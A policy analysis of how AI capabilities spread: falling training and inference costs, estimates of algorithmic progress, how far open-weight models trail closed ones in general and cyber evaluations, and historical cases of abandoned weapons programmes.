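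## Why a given capability becomes cheaper to build and run

A team without a copy of a model can train its own, usually for less than the first developer paid. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how such savings affect the spread of AI.

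### Who gains when training gets cheaper

In the model, a developer first converts money into compute and then compute into performance, which means a direct measure such as the share of images a program classifies correctly. If i is the investment in dollars, the developer can afford b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h is the price performance of the hardware. Those operations yield a performance of p = f_a(b), where f_a is the efficiency of the training methods. Together, the two steps give

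p = f_a(f_h(i))

A given AI capability becomes cheaper to build and run as chips and methods improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved the compute needed for a given result on ImageNet every nine months.

This has two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance as its cost falls. The performance effect is that actors who already had a good model can train a better one on the same budget.

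Pilz and colleagues follow three actors with fixed budgets: a large investor, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X. The large investor can do so after one round of improvements, the secondary actor after two, and the individual after three. By then, the two additional rounds have enabled the large investor to train models well beyond X. If X is dangerous, the time between the first and third rounds is available to prepare for its spread. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer.

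The leader stays ahead because the same improvements help everyone. If a better method triples what a dollar of computing achieves, an investor who spends 500 times as much as an individual still has a 500-fold advantage. The lead shrinks only when extra performance stops being useful. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now adds almost nothing and latecomers can catch up. Even then, a tiny lead may be worth a lot in a field like algorithmic trading, where the gains go to whoever is slightly faster.

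The leaders' advantage has probably been larger than the model implies, because their budgets have grown. GPT-4 reportedly cost roughly twenty times as much to train as GPT-3. Leaders also now share less of what they learn. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, and concludes that AI may spread more slowly than people often assume.

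### A formula for the falling cost

Suppose that efficiency improves by a factor of g every year and that chip prices stay constant. The cost of training a model with a given capability after t years is then

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

and the time it takes to reach a lower cost is

t = ln(C(0) / C(t)) / ln g

A training run that costs $500 million today has to become 500 times cheaper to cost $1 million. That takes about 5.7 years if g, the factor by which the cost falls each year, is 3, about 3.5 years if g is 6, and about 2.2 years if g is 16. An individual with $1 million must wait that long after an investor with $500 million first trains such a model, provided that neither budget changes and both can use the same methods.

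Cheaper chips shorten the wait. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, costs fall by a further factor of about 1.4 a year, and the wait falls from 5.7 years to 4.3. But the formula covers only the final training run and excludes salaries, data and failed experiments, which may not get cheaper at the same rate.

The formula also shows how quickly a legal limit on training compute would go out of date. If g is 6, a capability that requires ten times the permitted compute today will fit under the limit in about 1.3 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore argues that inspectors would have to monitor a growing amount of compute, or a large amount from the start.

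### Estimates of the yearly gain

Researchers have to estimate g from incomplete data, because many developers keep their training compute secret and most tests become too easy within a few years. The best-known estimate is about 3, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error L from its number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

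L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain however large the model and the dataset became, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially, as if better methods made every model and dataset larger by a fixed percentage each year. They found the growth rates that best fitted hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls this assumption clearly false and cites a critic who argues that true progress could be much slower or faster.

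Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To separate the two, the researchers studied three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation used the same methods and data but different amounts of compute, so comparing them gives k, which averaged 0.168. Among the leading models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

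This figure depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a yearly gain of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20. Across the three generations, the uncertainty runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. In the same equation, multiplying compute by 500, as the large investor's budget allows, adds 0.168 × ln 500, or 1.04 points, which is about the difference between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65).

The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Scher found the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median across the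 scores was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores Scher considered more informative was about 60-fold a year.

The individual slopes ranged from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, which took a great deal of compute. By Epoch's estimates, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores about a week later with far less. Scher acknowledges that a week of invention cannot explain that gap. A reader of the post suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold a year but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure to use.

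| Estimate | Yearly gain (g) | Stated range | Years from $500 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5–64 | 5.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, essay author's best guess | 10 | 2–50 | 2.7 |
| Scher, median | 16 | – | 2.2 |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20 | 2–200 | 2.1 |

The range in the first row is a later recalculation with newer data, which Epoch AI reports.

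The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measures how cheaply a follower can match a score someone else has already reached. Followers can learn from the leader's answers, and Scher counts models that did so, while Ho and colleagues tried to exclude them from their main estimate. Scher's data also come from 2023 to 2025 and include the benefits of later training stages such as reinforcement learning, which the estimate of 3 omits. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an earlier study of image recognition, explains that a harder target also makes progress look faster, because old methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach it.

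For the spread of AI, the follower's rate matters more. It is also less certain, and newer models may owe part of their scores to training aimed at the tests. The evidence shows that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, but not whether the factor is closer to 5 or to 20. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three sources, including a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, agree on a rate of 3 to 4. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the three measured the cost of running models, which can change at a different rate from the cost of training them.

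### The price of running a model

Companies advertise the price per token, and Scher found that for a given level of ability, this price fell by a median of 37-fold a year. But customers pay for finished work, and newer models often produce far more tokens per task because they reason at length before answering. If the price per token falls 40-fold while a task takes five times as many tokens, the price of the task falls only eightfold.

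*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) took this into account by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price per token available at the time. It then estimated how the price of achieving a given score changed from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price fell about 5-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science questions and almost 12-fold a year on a mathematics test. It fell much faster for high scores than for low ones, by 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The estimate for programming was also about 5-fold a year, but it rested on so few models that the data are consistent with no fall.

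Part of any fall in price may come from companies accepting lower profits. To exclude this effect, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer, so there is little room for a markup. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware improvements accounted for roughly 1.4-fold of that, and dividing them out leaves a gain of about 3-fold a year from better models and software.

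It is unclear whether the price of a task has kept falling since then. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the price from April 2025 onwards, but its results do not show whether it fell or rose. All its token counts date from July or August 2026, so for most months it combines that month's prices with token counts taken later.

A newer model can be cheaper to train than an older one but more expensive to run. Scher compares two of Alibaba's models, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher. Its price per token was similar, but it used many more tokens in its answers, so it cost more to use.

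### Rising costs at the frontier

The best available AI is getting more expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about 5-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of running the top-scoring model on their tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The price of the best result can rise even while the price of any given score falls. If the price of a given amount of computing falls tenfold, but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much of it, the best result becomes ten times as expensive. A country that wants to match the leaders every year therefore faces rising costs, but its costs fall if it settles for the abilities of two years ago.

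### Gains that small developers may miss

The formula uses the same g for everyone, which may be too generous to small developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Multiplying the individual gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the measured saving from all of them together was only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total stayed below 100-fold. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

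The researchers trace most of the difference to improvements that help more as training runs get larger. The main one is the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM and is now used in nearly all language models. In their experiments, it cut the computing needed by a factor of about 6 in very small runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. They extended the trend to the size of training runs in 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold from all improvements. That is a long extrapolation, because the largest model they trained had 29 million weights, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

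If future improvements follow the same pattern, the cost of a capability would fall more slowly as it came within reach of small budgets. Suppose g is 6 until the $500 million run costs $10 million, and 2 after that. The cost would then take about 5.5 years to fall to $1 million, instead of the 3.5 years it would take if g stayed at 6.

Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by factors of up to 8,000, and that technical progress mattered most below the frontier. This seems to conflict with the findings of Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, whose experiments mainly tested changes to a model's design and training method. The two results may be compatible, because in practice developers also benefit from better data and other models' outputs. The Epoch AI essay suggests that better data account for much of the progress that researchers had attributed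 to algorithms. If so, small developers may lose less than the experiments imply, provided they can get the data.

### Abilities that are expensive to use

Some recent abilities depend on letting a model compute for a long time before it answers. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Someone who can train or download such a model may still be unable to afford to run it at its best. The estimates of g all leave out this expense because they count only the compute used in training.

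Scher considers the omission minor for misuse, and cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A criminal who needs only one success can easily pay that, so whether the model can do the job matters more than the cost. The reader who questioned Scher's data replied that models are still far from catastrophic abilities, and that costs matter for the economically useful work they can do now. Both points seem right, because a high cost per task would do little to stop a single attack but would slow down a hospital system or an army that needs the same ability thousands of times a day.

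### How much followers depend on leaders

Some of the savings exist only because somebody else paid for the first model. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's BERT for 3 percent of the training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed to learn from. Followers also take less risk than the leader did because they know the capability is possible.

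If the leaders stopped publishing research and blocked every attempt to copy their models, costs would therefore probably fall more slowly, but they would still fall. Ho and colleagues found a yearly gain of about sixfold even after excluding the models they knew to be distilled, although developers may not have disclosed that some of the remaining models were distilled too. Hardware would also keep improving, and followers could still produce training data with the open-weight models already in circulation. Relying on those models alone, followers could make the same abilities cheaper, but they would need another way to go beyond them.

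## How far open models trail the best closed models

Falling costs help other developers match a leading closed model, but the public can download a matching model only if one of them publishes its weights. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Measurements from 2026 range from about two to ten months, partly because open models do better on some tests than on others and partly because researchers measure the lag in different ways.

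### Months behind and points behind

Researchers can measure how far open models trail closed ones in months, by counting the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's score, or in points, by subtracting that score from the best closed model's. Epoch AI does both with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind.

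These two figures seem inconsistent. Epoch AI reports that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points should amount to almost seven months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. Because every score is an estimate, Epoch recalculated the index many times, each time with a random resample of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, so a model that is probably somewhat worse can still count as level. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The remaining month is within the margin of error, because the true gap could be as small as 7 points, which is six months of progress.

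A higher-scoring closed model also widens the gap in points immediately, but it affects the lag only later, if open models take unusually long to match it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, 6.1 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap widened to 7.8 points. The lag grew by only three days, because it depends on when closed models first passed 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro did in November 2025.

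### The lag on general tests

Epoch's previous measurement, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points, so the lag had grown slightly by May 2026. Whether the gap is growing or shrinking depends on the starting date. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimates that the average gap across leading benchmarks fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost none in February 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, then rose to 3.3 points by July 2026.

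In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis explain these swings as a cycle in which a closed developer finds a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. They claim catching up takes half as long each time. An open model needed about 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, and K2.6 needed 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent. But GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the time fell by less than a third. Three cycles are also too few to establish a trend.

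In *Prediction*, Dborin extended a similar trend to forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 337 to 368 on a tracker kept by the engineer Sebastian Raschka.

Raschka's tracker, the newest measurement of the lag, uses one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index because the company often changes the tests in its main index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. These lags are shorter than Epoch's partly because Raschka measures on the day of release, when the lag is smallest, while Epoch averages over every day, including the long waits between releases. K3.1 Pro's lag, for example, had grown to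 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared.

All these figures describe the largest open models, which few people can run. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). A small firm running models on its own hardware is therefore much further behind than the headline figure.

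### The lag in hacking

Governments have tested models' hacking ability especially closely, because the lag gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers can download equally capable models without safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security, with five attempts at each, and had them carry out simulated attacks on whole networks. The main simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

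AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

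The range of 4 to 7 months applies to the best open model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another leading open model, was 5 months behind on the short tasks. But in the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new.

The American CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, using different tests. Since two institutes agree, the four-month figure is fairly solid for short hacking tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model's overall ability further back, close to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

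Neither result shows how soon open models will match today's best closed models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had ever measured, and AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same gains. Three months later, open models had not done so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

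K3 was also far behind on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent. The American models ran their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, for about 20 of the 41 flaws, but K3 never did.

Yet K3 was close to the frontier on general tests. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, estimated that K3 had cut the overall lag from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 lagged further in hacking than on general tests. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as White House officials allege, those answers would contain little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. The test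 results fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that Moonshot put less work into hacking.

Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before publishing the weights. The released model solved 81 percent of the problems on one of Moonshot's internal tests, and an unrestricted version solved 90.5 percent, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. So part of the lag in hacking is one company's choice, and its competitors may choose differently.

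Z.ai promoted the hacking skills of GLM-5.3, though it first gave access only to selected security partners. Z.ai said the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 only matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch's October 2026 cyber index. A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Later that month, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

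### Whether public tests flatter open models

Developers can read the questions in a public benchmark and train models on very similar tasks. This is harder with private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. In the first half of 2026, the first open model to pass a given score did so roughly four to six months after the first closed model on nine public benchmarks, and eight to ten months after on eight private ones. Epoch also acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

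CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include both kinds of test. The figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
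| OTIS AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The table only partly supports the suspicion about public tests. The science and mathematics tests are too easy for current models to show much of a gap, whether or not the models had seen the questions. ExploitBench is public and still shows a large gap. Difficulty therefore explains some of the contrast, and training aimed at public questions probably explains some of the rest.

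Poor hosting can also make open models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use another company that hosts the same weights. If that company makes a mistake in its software or settings, the model's score drops, and the loss can be hard to detect. This would affect private tests most. CAISI avoided the problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results on two public tests, so bad hosting probably doesn't explain the PortBench score. AISI used outside hosts for the open models and made no special effort to maximize their performance. It thinks its results slightly understate the models' ability.

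An open model can score close to leading closed models on tests and still trail them in ordinary use. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of command-line work and beat GPT-6 Astra. Agent Arena ranks models by how they perform in real work sessions, using signs such as whether users confirm that a task is finished or complain about the result. After more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but thirteenth overall, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 beat Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work.

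Six months is probably a better guess for the lag in general ability than the two to four months in the headlines, and the lag may be longer for difficult work that developers can't train models for. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index so that developers cannot train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

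### What keeps the lag short

Experience helps followers, as do more efficient training and distillation. Z.ai was founded in 2019, and its first GLM model dates from March 2021, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Lambert attributes R1 to DeepSeek's speed in adopting a new idea, reasoning models, and K3 to Moonshot's skill at scaling up known methods. A lag of a few months is plausible for teams this experienced, with or without distillation.

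Closed developers also shorten the measured lag when they hold back finished models. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February 2026. With a 114-day delay, an open model that matches the closed model 95 days after release is almost seven months behind the end of the closed model's training. Open developers also take time to release their models, which offsets some of this.

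This matters to outsiders only because the followers publish their weights, and few firms publish strong ones. By a rough count, five Chinese companies published weights close to the frontier in 2026: Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the phone maker Xiaomi. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that almost all of the largest and best open-weight models were Chinese. It named two exceptions, both American: Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines, and Nvidia's Nemotron. Amazon has since appeared on Raschka's tracker with Ergo, 175 days behind at release, and the French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 in November.

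Companies release open models for different reasons. Alibaba uses its models to bring customers to its cloud business, and Nvidia wants to sell more chips. Moonshot was short of computing capacity for K3, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that publishing the weights lets other companies host the model. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang says the most advanced abilities should be open to everyone. The company also has to satisfy investors, who valued it at $65 billion in July 2026 on 2025 revenue of $105 million. The Chinese government treats open models as a way to lead the world in AI by 2030 and supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion.

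These business models are not secure, apart from Nvidia's and Alibaba's, and some firms have already become more restrictive. Meta, whose Llama models were the leading open models before R1, kept its newer Muse Spark closed. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a stricter licence than K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest model. RedMonk also found that developers generally now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

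### If the Chinese firms stopped

Losing one Chinese supplier would make little difference. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), Moonshot and Xiaomi shared the top open-weight score of 54 on its index in April 2026, and DeepSeek scored 52. If Moonshot had not released K2.6 openly, the top open-weight score would still have been 54 because Xiaomi's model matched it.

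Losing all of them would have mattered much more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the stronger American open-weight models at the time, scored 140.8 on ECI, a level OpenAI's closed o1 had passed in December 2024. Anyone who had to rely on gpt-oss-120b in late May 2026 was about 17 months behind the frontier, while a K2.6 user was six months behind by the same strict count.

The non-Chinese alternatives have since improved. If every Chinese firm had stopped publishing weights after K3.1 Pro, copies of that model would have stayed in circulation, so the lag would have started at about three months in early December 2026 and grown by a month every month. If American or French developers could stay as close to the frontier as Ergo was at its release, one of them would match K3.1 Pro around the end of February 2027. From then on, the lag would be about six months at each new release and longer between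 releases. That is two or three times the Chinese firms' lag in 2026 on the same tracker, but far less than 17 months.

The five firms compete, so they are unlikely to stop together for commercial reasons. But the same government regulates all five, and its draft export rules could restrict all their largest models at once.

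## Technologies that were given up, and whether AI know-how could be lost

If every developer stopped publishing weights, other teams could still train new models as long as somebody knew how. Whether such knowledge can be lost is disputed. Most people assume it is permanent and usually cite nuclear weapons as the example, but MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the world could "uninvent" those weapons if people stopped practising the skills needed to build them.

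### The case for uninventing the bomb

The argument starts from the claim that building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge that can be written down and copied. Once tacit knowledge is lost, recreating it may be as hard as acquiring it the first time. So if all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, a state that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent it, even if it still had the old diagrams.

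According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the first plans for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, provided for 18 scientists and 20 assistants in 1942, because the physics seemed mostly settled. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Many of them worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles.

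MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers had computer programs up to a million lines long, yet they called a prediction "pretty good" if the actual explosion came within 25 percent of it, and they relied on judgement for the rest. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One interviewee had tried to put the craft into a classified textbook and failed. The United States had about fifty good designers at the time. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration told Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that by 2005 the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment could fit in one bus.

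Copying the bomb was also slow. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviets needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Britain needed five years, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. It initially planned for fewer than 400 staff to work on both reactors and weapons, but by 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on the weapons alone.

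This evidence is not conclusive. Some of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress skills that only testing could teach, though MacKenzie found that colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The Soviet and British programmes also had to produce their own plutonium, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. The closest to a clean comparison is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which had access to Los Alamos's data and to American nuclear material. Its first two tests failed badly, and its first success came two and a half years after it opened. But Livermore had deliberately tried new designs, so its failures are weak evidence of how hard it is to copy an existing one.

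Other evidence points the opposite way. Writing in the mid-1990s, MacKenzie found that every foreign programme seemed to have succeeded with its first test, although North Korea's first test, in 2006, fell well short of the yield it had announced. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore, in the 1960s, asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Their design was credible, but they never had to build it, and most of the difficulties had arisen in building.

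MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their conclusion. A later team would know that the task was possible, which the first team did not. Nuclear power stations and makers of industrial explosives would preserve related skills. A crude bomb might need much less skill than a modern one, if its builders could get the material. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they concede that South Africa took some of these short cuts.

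The evidence therefore suggests that losing know-how is more likely to delay a technology's return than to prevent it. MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it slows a rearming state and gives others more time to notice. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of lasting disarmament, along with dismantling the institutions and materials and changing what people think the weapons are for.

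### Five technologies that states gave up or held back

People can abandon a technology without forgetting it. An opinion piece in Common Dreams gives the example of physicist Edward Teller's proposal to melt Arctic ice with hydrogen bombs. The idea is still in libraries, but nobody uses it. The cases below are harder tests because somebody wanted, or might have wanted, the technology. The times in the last column are rough judgements of how long a capable state would need.

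| Technology | What stopped | Who enforced it | What survived | Time to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Six finished devices and a seventh under construction | The president, then international inspectors | Uranium, enrichment skills, former staff | A few years |
| Biological weapons programmes | The American programme in 1969 and, officially, the Soviet one in 1992 | National leaders; the 1972 treaty has no inspectorate | Microbiology, laboratories, natural pathogens | Months to years |
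| Declared chemical weapons | About 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents | International inspectors | Recipes and a chemical industry | Months |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | About 99 percent of production and use | Governments, using trade restrictions and aid | Recipes and similar factories | Months |
| Human reproductive cloning | Attempts to produce a cloned baby | National laws and scientific opinion | Animal cloning | Unknown |

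South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up voluntarily. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that dismantled them, dates the decision to the months after F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. The threat from Soviet-backed forces in Angola was receding, and the weapons had become a liability for a government seeking acceptance abroad. Technicians began dismantling the first device in July 1990 and returned the last of the highly enriched uranium to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation in September 1991. South African History Online reports that officials also destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents, and that the aim was later described as preventing a successor government from rebuilding the weapons.

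The uranium remained in South Africa, under inspection. This mattered more than the documents, because the enrichment plant had produced its first weapons material about seven years after construction began, and then supplied enough for less than one device a year, whereas engineers had finished the first device, without its uranium, within about three years of the programme's approval. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, adds that enrichment skills outlived the weapons. In 1993 a former weapons plant was making magnets of a kind used in uranium centrifuges.

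A South African government that changed its mind in the 1990s could therefore probably have built a simple device within a few years. A reliable weapon might have taken longer, since Kelley found that a safety defect had left the original programme without a usable device from 1982 to 1988. By 2026 the programme had been closed for about 35 years and most of its staff had presumably retired, so South Africa is nearing the conditions that MacKenzie and Spinardi described. Nobody has tried to rebuild the weapons, so the argument is untested.

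President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 and had its stocks destroyed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this only in 1992. Skill does seem to matter in making and using these weapons, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed in its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s.

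The same cult did make sarin, a nerve agent, and killed more than ten people with it in the Tokyo underground in 1995. Chemical weapons are easier to make again, so destroying a stockpile removes much less of the capability. The United States destroyed the world's last declared stocks in July 2023. Syria had handed over its declared stocks in 2014, but inspectors later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin again in 2017.

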